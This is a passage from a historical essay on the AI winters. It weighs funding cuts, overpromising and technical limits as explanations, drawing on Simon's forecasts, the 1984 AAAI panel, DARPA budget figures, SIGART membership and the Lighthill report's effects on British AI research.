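The most serious difficulty for the funding account is that sponsors rarely abandon research that is visibly working. Even AI's dependence on a few agencies resulted partly from technical failure. IBM had money, computers and staff who had contributed to the earliest AI research, but according to the National Research Council, an internal report of about 1960 opposed broad support for the field.

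Haigh makes a similar comparison for the 1980s between expert systems and relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and both reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. The database companies found lasting customers, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses, but most buyers of expert-system software struggled to use it effectively. A field with customers can survive the loss of a government sponsor, so AI's lack of them supports both the technical and the funding explanations.

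Defenders of the funding account can reply that sponsors misjudge research, especially when it has few users or its benefits are years away. DARPA ended its speech programme amid a dispute over whether the researchers had met their targets. Sponsors can also change their aims. After the Mansfield Amendment, a project that was making good progress could still be unsuitable for Defense Department money because it had no direct military use.

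This reply is more convincing when one agency pays for most of a field, because a single misjudgement or change of policy can then be enough to end a boom. By the late 1980s AI had many more sponsors, including large companies and several governments, which are unlikely to have all made the same mistake independently. Funding explains that winter only if something affected many sponsors at once, such as the collapse of the Lisp machine market or DARPA's retreat from Strategic Computing.

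## The view that overpromising turned limits into cuts

Many AI researchers think that neither technical limits nor funding decisions explain the winters on their own. In their view, researchers turned technical limits into a reason for cuts by promising to overcome them soon. A program that can plan only three steps ahead will disappoint a sponsor who expected thirty, but not one who expected two. Sponsors who had heard the same promises could also lose patience at about the same time.

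Broken promises can also help explain when the cuts came, because a forecast that something will happen within ten years fails on a particular date.

Even Haigh, who denies that there was a first winter, accepts part of this view. In his Communications of the ACM column *Conjoined Twins*, he writes that by the early 1970s concern over broken promises was making government and military funders reluctant to keep supporting some of the best-known AI projects.

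### Simon's forecasts

Herbert Simon made the most famous early forecasts. Some come from a 1957 talk written with Newell, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. The others come from Simon's 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, and Muehlhauser quote the passages.

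| Year | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics value, and most theories in psychology will take the form of programs or qualitative statements | 1967 |
| 1960 | Machines will duplicate the brain's abilities to solve problems and handle information | 1970 |
| 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work that a man can do | 1980 |
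| 1960 | Machines will be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation | well before 1985 |

Deep Blue fulfilled the chess forecast thirty years late. In a 1994 interview that Langlois cites, Simon maintained that all the other forecasts had come true.

Muehlhauser doubts that the forecast for 1980 was as bold as it sounds, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. In Simon's example, computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, so a company should give the investments to the computers and the grievances to the executives. But the computers are still better at both jobs, so Simon's technical forecast was about as bold as it sounds, even though his economic one was fairly moderate.

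Many of Simon's colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty. Journalists also exaggerated some of the claims. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

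### When a prediction becomes a promise

Simon and Newell called their statements predictions, but Garvey treats them as promises. Linguists class a promise as an illocutionary act, an act performed by speaking, which in this case commits the speaker to a future course of action. A researcher who takes money to build a machine and does not build it has therefore failed to meet an obligation, whereas a weather forecaster who gets tomorrow wrong has just made a mistake. Sponsors may then distrust the researcher's next proposal, even if it is a good one. Garvey thinks this happened around 1970, when AI researchers lost the credibility they needed to make promises.

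In 1958, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that Simon and Newell's forecasts were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". They replied that they hoped to make intellectual leaders pay attention to developments only a decade away. Garvey credits the forecasts with persuading ARPA to fund AI.

However, Licklider, who directed ARPA's first computing office, seems unlikely to have been a sponsor misled by Simon, because he had published a much more cautious view. In a 1960 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Until then, people and computers would have to work together, and Licklider thought that this period might last anywhere from 10 to 500 years.

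Pierce, who chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, had never believed the promises. At a 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to make him more optimistic about computers. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and asked how long he would have to wait. His scepticism about machine translation five years later was therefore probably not a reaction to broken promises, though the agencies that acted on the ALPAC report may have been reacting to them.

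### Moravec's account

The best-known account of how the promises grew comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s. He gave it to Daniel Crevier, who published it in a 1993 history of AI, and Garvey quotes it. Moravec recalled that many researchers were "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". Their first promises to DARPA had been much too optimistic, and they delivered far less. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. According to Moravec, people at DARPA decided that some researchers "were going to be taught a lesson", and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

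This is one participant's recollection, published about twenty years later, and Moravec was not among the officials who made the decisions. In a 1982 Fortune interview quoted by Muehlhauser, Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, independently said that researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

But Winston said this exaggeration happened when AI funding was hard to get. If he was right, the shortage of money caused some of the exaggeration as well as resulting from it. A funding shock could start the cycle by making laboratories promise more as they competed for less money. When they failed to deliver, sponsors would have a reason to cut funding again.

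In the 1984 panel transcribed in McDermott and colleagues, Ron Ohlander, a DARPA official, gave a less personal reason for one of the agency's cuts. He thought DARPA had sacrificed its speech programme to start newer projects, and said most of its AI work had stayed intact. He had not been at the agency at the time, so his evidence is also second-hand.

### Threats in place of promises

Garvey argues that in the 1980s researchers raised money with threats because sponsors no longer trusted their promises. Feigenbaum praised Japan's Fifth Generation project in a speech in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. Garvey thinks that a threat, like a promise, commits the speaker to a course of action. This describes Feigenbaum's tour poorly, since he was warning Americans about Japan's plans, not his own.

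Still, the warning only made sense if expert systems could do roughly what the Japanese hoped. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and critic of AI, noted in a 1983 review that American AI leaders had said 25 years earlier that they had nearly achieved much the same goals. Not everyone felt obliged to produce results in return for the new money. Garvey quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

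### The "Dark Ages" panel

By 1984 some researchers were worried enough to hold a panel on the subject at the American AI association's annual meeting in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by describing a worst case five years ahead. Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM and an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, describe much of what followed.

| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
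|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as its autonomous vehicles fail | Partly true: DARPA dropped its vehicle and the government curtailed new spending, but work on speech recognition went well |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | Partly true: the government removed the project's AI goals but stayed in computing |
| Every start-up fails | Largely true: many makers of AI hardware and software tools failed or moved into other work |
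| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Partly true: Texas Instruments left the field, but Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) still had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | False: for example, Cyc, a large project to give a program everyday knowledge, continued |
| Researchers rename their projects | True of many |

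Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster McDermott had outlined was happening "just as described". That is a little too strong, because McDermott had exaggerated on purpose, and most of what he outlined came true in a milder form.

Renaming had started before the crash. An audience member from a large company said that its AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems". Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes a University of Washington history saying that research programmes later disguised themselves under other names to keep their funding.

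McDermott said that "some" already called the situation he had described an "AI winter". The term was a play on nuclear winter, the severe cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. Someone had asked McDermott whether "nuclear winter" meant a loss of funding for nuclear weapons. He used "AI winter" for a possible future, and historians later applied it to the 1970s as well.

People often get the speakers wrong. A 2014 version of an online encyclopedia article, *AI winter*, attributes the warning to Schank and Minsky, and other accounts attribute it to Schank and John McDermott. Minsky was not on the panel. One speaker only mentioned attending a seminar with him that week. The speakers after Drew McDermott were Mitchell Waldrop of Science magazine, Roger Schank of Yale, Ohlander, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who disagreed with the warning.

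The encyclopedia article also describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, but Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried about large companies setting up AI groups with barely trained staff. He expected that when those groups produced less than expected, company presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials, and the government would lose interest too. Schank also admitted to overpromising. Ten years earlier, when his colleague Eugene Charniak told him he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he now thought fifty might not be enough.

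John McDermott doubted that disappointment would make people stop paying. He considered four mistaken expectations: that AI systems could do almost anything, that a day's training was enough to build one, that every project would succeed, and that a successful system would never make mistakes. He thought in each case that people would learn more about the technology and carry on, as long as some systems were useful. Another member of the audience objected that the companies spending the most on hastily trained groups did have high expectations.

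Companies did leave, but this does not quite refute John McDermott. According to Haigh, businesses that bought expert-system software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it. A product that costs more than it saves will lose customers even if nobody exaggerated its abilities.

### Overpromising without a winter

If overpromising were enough to cause a winter, other parts of computing should have had one. Graphics and databases also fell short of their early forecasts at first, but Haigh notes that they later met them. McCarthy promoted "utility computing", in which huge central facilities would supply computing power as power stations supply electricity. It failed in the 1960s but succeeded decades later as cloud computing.

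Ohlander gave the panel a similar example from the Navy. In about three years at its electronics command, he had looked at nearly every project there that involved computers, and all of them had been in trouble. Many failed, ran late or went over budget. The government kept buying such systems because enough of them worked.

These comparisons suggest that AI differed mainly in how little it delivered, which is closer to the ceiling account. Measuring how much the promises contributed to the cuts would require a field that progressed just as slowly but promised much less. South Korea, where there was an early warning against exaggeration, is perhaps the nearest case, but its AI field was too new for a fair comparison.

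More recently, IBM promoted its Watson system as a way to transform health care. The Wire Science reports that the consultancy McKinsey, swayed by IBM's boasts, predicted that nurses would become 30 to 50 per cent more productive. It also reports that a 2019 IEEE Spectrum article concluded that Watson had "overpromised". But overall investment in AI kept rising, probably because other companies were getting good results with other methods. Overpromising seems more dangerous when a whole field depends on one method or a few sponsors.

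### What a forecaster would watch

On this view, a forecaster should watch the gap between what researchers and companies claim and what they deliver. The gap can widen even while a method is improving. If a laboratory promises to make its program ten times better but makes it only three times better, it may lose its sponsor without having reached a technical limit. A field that promised little may keep its funding even after it reaches one.

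Grant proposals and sales pitches are better evidence of what was promised than public lectures, because sponsors paid based on them. Regular use is better evidence than a demonstration that a system did what was promised. At the 1984 panel, someone asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1, which John McDermott had built to configure DEC's computers. McDermott named several but did not know how much their owners used them or what they saved, which should have worried investors.

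A wide gap between promises and results is much less useful for predicting when funding will stop. Drew McDermott saw the danger in 1984 but thought even a mild version of the worst case was unlikely. Ohlander expected government funding to grow, and for several years it did.

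## Whether AI research shrank in the 1970s

The technical, financial and overpromising accounts are all based on the assumption that AI declined in the 1970s. Haigh disputes this for the United States in Communications of the ACM. He thinks the idea of a winter from 1974 to 1980 comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history. Any slowdown in defence funding would have been worst at a few famous laboratories, whose staff and graduates later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Researchers elsewhere left fewer recollections, so later readers could easily mistake a slowdown at MIT or Stanford for a general one.

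### How many people took an interest

Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew by about 19 per cent a year before the Lighthill report appeared and 23 per cent a year afterwards, when the winter should have been at its worst.

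The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. By 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART, which implies that the proportion in 1969 was at most about one in forty. AI was therefore growing faster than computer science as a whole.

Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. Without attendance figures for earlier years, this shows only that the field was large, but other evidence suggests it was growing. In the 2023 talk *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, when universities were making the subject a regular part of computer science degrees. In 1979 researchers founded a national AI association independent of the ACM.

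Haigh's least convincing measure is how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in books. In Google's Ngram viewer, which charts the frequency of words in a large collection of books, the phrase rose steadily from 1970 to 1980, while "cybernetics" and "automata" became much rarer. But it stopped rising for a few years in the mid-1960s, just after ARPA had begun to fund AI on a large scale. Those were some of the field's best-funded years, so the phrase's frequency is a poor guide to funding. Authors also use the phrase when they are attacking the field, as Dreyfus did in a 1972 book.

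### Interest is not money

People can join an interest group without doing research or receiving grants. A few years later, SIGART's bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many sites with fewer workers, and a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Much of the growth in membership could have come from this last group. Haigh does not break the figures down, and he concedes that people at the highly visible sites may have suffered.

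Growth in a field can make a funding shortage worse. If funding had stayed the same after 1973 while the number of people seeking it grew as fast as SIGART, each of them would have had about a third as much by 1978. Many researchers would have felt poorer even though no sponsor had cut its budget.

SIGART membership is also an uncertain guide to confidence in AI. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the ACM's highest honour, were AI specialists. After Newell and Simon shared the award in 1975, no AI researcher won it for 19 years, while nine people won it for work on the theory of computing. Haigh, who gives these figures in Communications of the ACM, warns that major awards come years after the research they honour. The gap therefore cannot show when confidence fell, but it suggests that senior computer scientists were less impressed by AI than the people joining SIGART were.

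By some accounts, the research itself was going fairly well. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, finds it curious that AI researchers and outsiders both doubted the field during an "immensely fruitful time period". One example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that helped doctors diagnose blood infections. Its builders worked on it from 1972 to 1980, throughout the supposed winter. They kept MYCIN's medical rules separate from the part of the program that applied them, which let other people reuse that part with rules on a different subject. Much of the expert-system software that companies sold in the 1980s descended from it.

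However, good research in the 1970s does not prove that funding was secure. Skinner's own chapter on the politics of these years has "the Crisis in Research Funding" in its title.

### What ARPA spent

ARPA's budget should be a better test than membership. Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, writes that AI research "virtually owes its progress" to the agency's computing office. If that office had sharply cut its AI funding, a rise in membership could hardly have made up for the loss.

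No year-by-year figures for ARPA's AI spending between 1970 and 1975 have turned up, so nobody can adjust that spending for inflation. The National Research Council gives federal AI totals only from 1984. It found that Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford kept most of their funding, but reports this without yearly sums or any mention of inflation.

Prices rose quickly in the 1970s, so a laboratory with a fixed grant could buy less each year. According to Roland and Shiman, Robert Fossum, who became DARPA's director in 1977, told Congress that the agency's total funding had fallen steadily in constant dollars from 1970 to 1976. The three universities' funding may therefore have held steady in dollars but lost some of its purchasing power. DARPA also worked on lasers, submarine detection and armoured vehicles, so a decline in its total budget can't have been a judgment on AI in particular.

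DARPA's budget statement to Congress for fiscal year 1978 gives some figures for the later 1970s. The line closest to general AI research was called Intelligent Systems. DARPA listed funding separately for image understanding, which aims to make computers interpret pictures, and for speech processing.

| Millions of dollars, by fiscal year | 1976 (spent) | 1977 (estimate) | 1978 (estimate) | 1979 (estimate) |
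|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Systems | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Intelligent Systems in 1976 dollars | 8.0 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Image understanding | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Speech processing | 5.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| All of DARPA | 214.0 | 235.4 | 280.5 | 322.4 |

The adjustment for inflation relies on DARPA's statements. The agency asked for 19 per cent more dollars in 1978 than in 1977 and described this as a 13 per cent increase in real terms. Dividing 1.19 by 1.13 gives inflation of about 5.5 per cent. DARPA's statement a year later implies about 6 per cent for 1979. The second row of the table uses these rates and assumes 5.5 per cent for 1977 as well.

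On these figures, DARPA planned to spend 28 per cent less on Intelligent Systems in 1979 than in 1976, after inflation. It expected its total budget to grow by about 28 per cent in real terms over the same period, so the share going to Intelligent Systems would fall from 3.7 to 2.1 per cent. DARPA apparently preferred to spend its growing budget on other things. A general shortage of money might explain a squeeze on AI before 1976, but it does not explain this planned cut.

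Federal support for computer science as a whole was growing too. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* reports a study for the ACM that found the four main federal sources together spent just over $50 million in 1976 and nearly ten times as much roughly a decade later. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, but inflation could account for only a small part of the rise.

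The budget lines have serious weaknesses as evidence. Only the 1976 figures record money DARPA had already spent. For 1977, it expected to spend $16.8 million on computer and communications sciences, the heading that includes Intelligent Systems, but spent $14.3 million. Its later statement does not break down the $14.3 million, so AI may have accounted for most of the shortfall or none of it.

Some AI work also appeared elsewhere in the budget. By 1978 DARPA was developing programs that let military users question a database in ordinary English. This was part of its work on command and control, for which it requested $40 million in 1979. A researcher who moved to such a project would no longer be funded under the Intelligent Systems line but would still be working on AI.

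This probably happened quite often, because George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wanted practical results. Roland and Shiman write that he cut basic AI research, pushed the field towards applications and held the computing office's total budget flat. Basic research fell from about 60 per cent of the office's spending at the beginning of the decade to 42 per cent by fiscal year 1980. With a flat total, that change would cut spending on basic research by 30 per cent before inflation. The percentages include work on computer networks and other subjects, so the cut to basic AI research may have been larger or smaller.

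### The laboratories that felt it

A funding cut at a few laboratories could have damaged the whole field if those laboratories supplied most of its ideas. They did supply most of its leaders. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy each gave one of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference, and two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those two gave three more. The textbooks Haigh counted had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford. SIGART's new members may have depended on these laboratories for methods and teachers, even if they received no ARPA money.

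But these laboratories suffered differently. The National Research Council found that DARPA moved money out of robotics in the mid-1970s, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation from the university's AI laboratory. SRI had built the robot Shakey, which required new work on planning and machine vision, and had committed so heavily to robotics that "winter" may be a fair description of what happened there.

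Moravec recalled even harsher cuts, with DARPA reducing some contracts from two million dollars a year to almost nothing. Two million dollars was a quarter of the Intelligent Systems budget line in 1976. His account is hard to reconcile with the Council's finding about the three main universities, unless DARPA moved the money to other projects on the same campuses. Ohlander's belief that most of the agency's AI work stayed intact fits the Council's finding better. It is impossible to say who was right without the contracts themselves.

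Researchers who kept their funding still lost some of their freedom. Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. Officials then had to justify that line to the Defense Department and Congress, and after the Mansfield Amendment they had to justify it on military grounds. This added to the pressure on laboratories to report results. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, as saying that milestones were a problem for basic research because "there's no way to schedule discoveries."

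AI researchers were adapting to these demands before Heilmeier arrived. *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense* (1973), a draft report in McCarthy's files, listed potential military applications and milestones for reaching them. It also admitted that researchers had found it hard to turn their early results into general principles. So if sponsors were losing patience, they had some technical grounds.

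### Outside the United States

Haigh's figures are weak evidence about Britain, where most accounts blame the Lighthill report for a collapse in support. Britain had only one important AI laboratory, so it could have had a real winter even while an American society gained thousands of members. Haigh doubts only that the British cuts set off an international collapse.

Research activity in other countries makes a worldwide decline less likely. The 1973 draft described active groups with considerable accomplishments in Japan as well as Britain, and said that other European countries were becoming active and that systematic research had only just started in the Soviet Union. These are impressions rather than statistics, and they date from the start of the supposed winter.

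### What is left to explain

Haigh makes a good case against a general American winter in the 1970s. The number of people interested in AI grew quickly, and there is no sign that total funding collapsed, although the budgets for 1970 to 1975 are missing and could change that judgement. His evidence is much weaker against the technical explanation. A field can attract many students even when its methods have stopped improving, and Haigh agrees that AI's methods failed to deliver what their inventors had promised.

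The remaining American decline was a squeeze on basic research at a few laboratories that depended on ARPA. It began with demands for military relevance around 1970 and probably tightened under Heilmeier, when the agency's priorities moved away from AI. Technical limits would have affected everyone who used the same methods, including the people at smaller universities who kept joining SIGART. But the squeeze fell mainly on researchers funded by ARPA, so the agency's decisions are the more likely trigger, even if disappointing results made those decisions easier to defend.

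## The Lighthill report: technical verdict or administrative decision

Britain looks like the simplest case of an AI winter because it had one main sponsor and one leading laboratory, and support for AI fell soon after the SRC published Lighthill's survey in 1973. Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion in search, but the SRC also wanted a survey for reasons that had little to do with search, including the price of a computer and a feud at Edinburgh.

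### Why the SRC wanted a survey

By 1971 the SRC was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research, and some researchers wanted expensive equipment. Edinburgh was pressing for DEC's PDP-10, the computer that most American AI researchers used. Michie explained in Lighthill and colleagues that its main attraction was the stock of programs American laboratories had written for it. British computers had nothing comparable. According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, Sussex also wanted money for American hardware, and the SRC seems to have worried about the cost.

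Edinburgh's senior researchers were also quarrelling. Michie had started the group in a flat in 1963 and later persuaded two Cambridge scientists, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, to join him. He wanted to find principles for designing intelligent robots, while the other two were interested in what programs could reveal about the human mind. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. Bushell writes that the others then argued over who should do the administration and who could use the computers.

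Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, says the SRC invited Lighthill to review the field because it had heard about this discord. Howe had taken over Gregory's group and knew everyone involved, but he was an interested party and quotes no SRC document. The cost of the computers would have been a reason for a review even without the discord.

Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill was a Cambridge expert on fluid flow who had earlier directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. The SRC wanted an outsider so that the review would be unbiased. However, Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), which draws on Lighthill's and Michie's papers, found that the SRC gave the "apparently independent" report a preliminary steer. Bushell, relying on Agar, calls the steer quite strong.

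Evidence that the SRC steered Lighthill does not prove that it dictated his conclusions. Agar also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. According to an obituary that Agar cites, Lighthill once held back a major paper on the noise of moving air for sixteen months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. Given these views, he was likely to be hard on research without an obvious use, whether or not the SRC prompted him.

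Lighthill's expenses for the two-month review show 39 full days of work at £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. He thanked about fifty people in the report, but Michie complained that McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans were included only because Lighthill had read their work. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robots. Lighthill acknowledged his inexperience and described the survey as a lay person's "highly personal view".

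### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill divided AI research into categories A, B and C. Category A was advanced automation, programs intended to do a useful job such as reading printed letters or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system, for example by building a model of part of the brain and comparing it with experiments. The B in category B stood for "bridge" and "building robots". This category covered machines that coordinated a camera and a mechanical hand, but also programs that played chess, solved puzzles or conversed about a table top.

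Lighthill thought A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, and that B had largely failed. The categories also made B harder to defend. Researchers could justify a project in A by its usefulness and one in C by what it explained about the brain, but a project in B had to contribute something to A or C. If B contributed little, AI was not really a single field, and the SRC could treat A as engineering and C as biology.

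This conclusion depended as much on the categories as on what the programs could do. McCarthy objected that the categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving independently of any application and of how brains work. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. McCarthy thought that anyone who took the categories seriously would immediately lose touch with most AI researchers.

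Michie disliked Lighthill's categories too, but Agar found that they closely resembled Michie's own. In a survey of British computing that the SRC published in 1965, Michie had drawn the field as a dumb-bell, with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Because of the resemblance, Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his categories from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

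Some of Lighthill's case against category B, building robots, was not technical. He tentatively suggested that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

Lighthill's comparison of AI with ordinary engineering was more serious. A British company had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had convinced the safety authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy answered that this system relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway, and that an aircraft landing on a dirt strip would need AI to find the strip and notice any cows or potholes. He admitted that AI was not nearly ready for the even harder problem of driving a car.

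Neither disputed that the landing system worked or that AI could not yet do the harder tasks. They disagreed about how long a sponsor should wait for research that might eventually make those tasks possible.

The same disagreement came up in 1973, when the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London in which Michie, Gregory and McCarthy opposed Lighthill. McCarthy later recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, whose own subject was fluid flow, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. The BBC left this exchange out of the broadcast. If McCarthy remembered it correctly, Lighthill applied the same standard to his own subject as to AI, but it was a very severe one. Other researchers kept working on turbulence and made considerable advances.

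### What the experts told the SRC

The SRC printed four replies with Lighthill's survey. Sutherland wanted B to stand for "basic" research into what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He believed that most of the field's new ideas had come from B, and that A and C would run short of ideas and trained people without it. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that the science of aerodynamics is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight, and that wind tunnels are equipment for testing it. Robots were likewise equipment for testing a theory of intelligence, though he conceded that the theory was still primitive.

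Needham, who broadly agreed with Lighthill, thought that AI researchers were taking credit for other people's ideas. Sutherland had described it as a recent insight that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before considering its meaning. Needham had first met this idea sixteen years earlier, in work on language and computers, and it was not new then. But he didn't want the SRC to abandon AI. He thought the label covered work too varied for any single policy, so refusing to support AI would penalise good projects, and giving it special access to money would waste resources.

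Longuet-Higgins also took Lighthill's side on most points, even though he worked at Edinburgh. He thought AI's scientific value lay in what it could reveal about human thought. Bushell credits him with coining the term "cognitive science" in this reply. He disagreed with Lighthill mainly about the brain. Lighthill was more interested in its physical structure, while Longuet-Higgins expected more from programs that expressed theories of language, vision and other mental abilities. He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research.

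The replies were less favourable to British AI than to AI in general. Sutherland, the strongest defender of basic research apart from Michie, said Britain had little first-class work of that kind and that much of it was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He thought spending a large sum straight away, such as £1 million, would be unprofitable. He wanted the SRC to send good young researchers to the United States, provide a PDP-10, and give generous support for five to seven years to anyone in Britain who could make a real contribution. Michie rejected this view of British research and cited a favourable assessment of his unit by Nilsson, then at SRI.

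The SRC also had a 1972 report from its own advisers, a panel of computer professionals, that recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Longuet-Higgins thought the panel's reasoning was poor, but the SRC could have cited the report as expert support for expansion. None of the people the SRC asked to comment on Lighthill's survey recommended closing the field down.

### What Britain cut

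Lighthill left detailed decisions to the SRC's boards and committees. His survey contained no costed proposals and did not recommend a cut of any particular size, and the published version omitted all his specific comments on British projects.

Lighthill did, however, make an argument about money. He wrote that where military agencies such as ARPA paid for AI, scientists often avoided disagreeing in public in the hope of increasing total science funding. He thought that a poorer country such as Britain could not afford this and had to compare different views of the field before spending. This is a reasonable argument for being selective, but it doesn't bear on whether a method has reached its limits.

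Lighthill also refused to write a summary, because he believed such a report was valuable only to people who read all of it. Many people in British science seem to have known it only by its reputation as an attack on AI, although Lighthill had expected substantial progress in both A and C.

Later accounts describe severe consequences. Howe writes of a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted a decade, and Bushell says that funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly". Russell and Norvig describe the report as the basis for a government decision to end support for AI in most British universities. But Howe and Bushell do not say how much the SRC spent on AI before or after 1973, so the size of the cut is unclear. Losing support at most universities may also have mattered less than it sounds, since the two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex.

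Edinburgh did not close its AI research. A university committee under Norman Feather consulted people inside and outside Edinburgh, and in 1974 it recommended keeping the research but reorganising it. Howe describes what happened to the main groups, and the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* gives the date when Michie's unit ended.

| Edinburgh researchers | What happened to them |
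|---|---|
| Michie | Moved to a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, which lasted until 1977 |
| Longuet-Higgins | Left for Sussex in 1974 |
| Bernard Meltzer, who led work on automated reasoning | Became the first head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Howe, who led Gregory's former group | Succeeded Meltzer as head in 1977 |
| Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, who worked on the theory of computation | Moved to the computer science department in 1979 |

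The new department began teaching undergraduates in 1974–75. One of its researchers, David Warren, developed Edinburgh Prolog, a logic programming language that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. Alan Bundy showed how a program could control its search for the solution to a mathematical problem by reasoning about that search. Some of Britain's most influential AI research therefore took place during its supposed winter.

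However, Howe says the department had only four academic staff before it began to expand in the 1980s. This figure doesn't show how much the department shrank because of Lighthill, since Howe gives no figure for 1973 and Burstall and Plotkin had moved to computer science.

Robotics probably suffered most. By 1973 Edinburgh's robot Freddy II could assemble objects from a heap of parts, but robotics is missing from Howe's list of the subjects that dominated the department over the next ten years. Its decline may not have been a direct result of Lighthill's verdict on building robots, since he had put automatic assembly in category A, called it possibly one of the most promising areas there, and noted approvingly that Japan was planning to spend £40 million on it. Michie also had some claim to be practical. In 1969 he and Howe had founded a company to sell POP-2, a programming language from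 the Edinburgh laboratory, although its development costs outstripped demand.

If the SRC and the university had followed Lighthill's technical judgement closely, they would have had good reason to keep developing Freddy II for factory work. Michie's isolation at Edinburgh seems to have contributed at least as much to the decline of robotics there as that judgement did.

### Whether American sponsors took notice

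Howe says the report also reduced confidence in AI in the United States, but to a lesser extent. Haigh finds it unclear whether the report influenced American funders. ARPA was already demanding military relevance before Lighthill began his review, so the report cannot have started the pressure on American laboratories. At most, it gave officials who already wanted to cut AI funding another document to cite.

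American researchers took the report seriously. According to Agar's notes, Nilsson and ten others at SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California wrote to Flowers in May 1973, and SRI's Charles Rosen wrote two weeks later. These letters show that American researchers cared what the SRC thought of AI, but not that their own sponsors did. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times as large as the British one, so ARPA is unlikely to have let a short British survey decide what to do with it.

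### The revival of 1982–1983

British support returned almost ten years later. In September 1982 the SRC, by then called the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a broad name for programs such as expert systems. The council accepted the meeting's findings, which became part of the Alvey Programme, a scheme begun in 1983 for joint research in information technology by British companies and universities. In October 1982 Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, whom Lighthill had also thanked in 1972, completed a new review of British AI research and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

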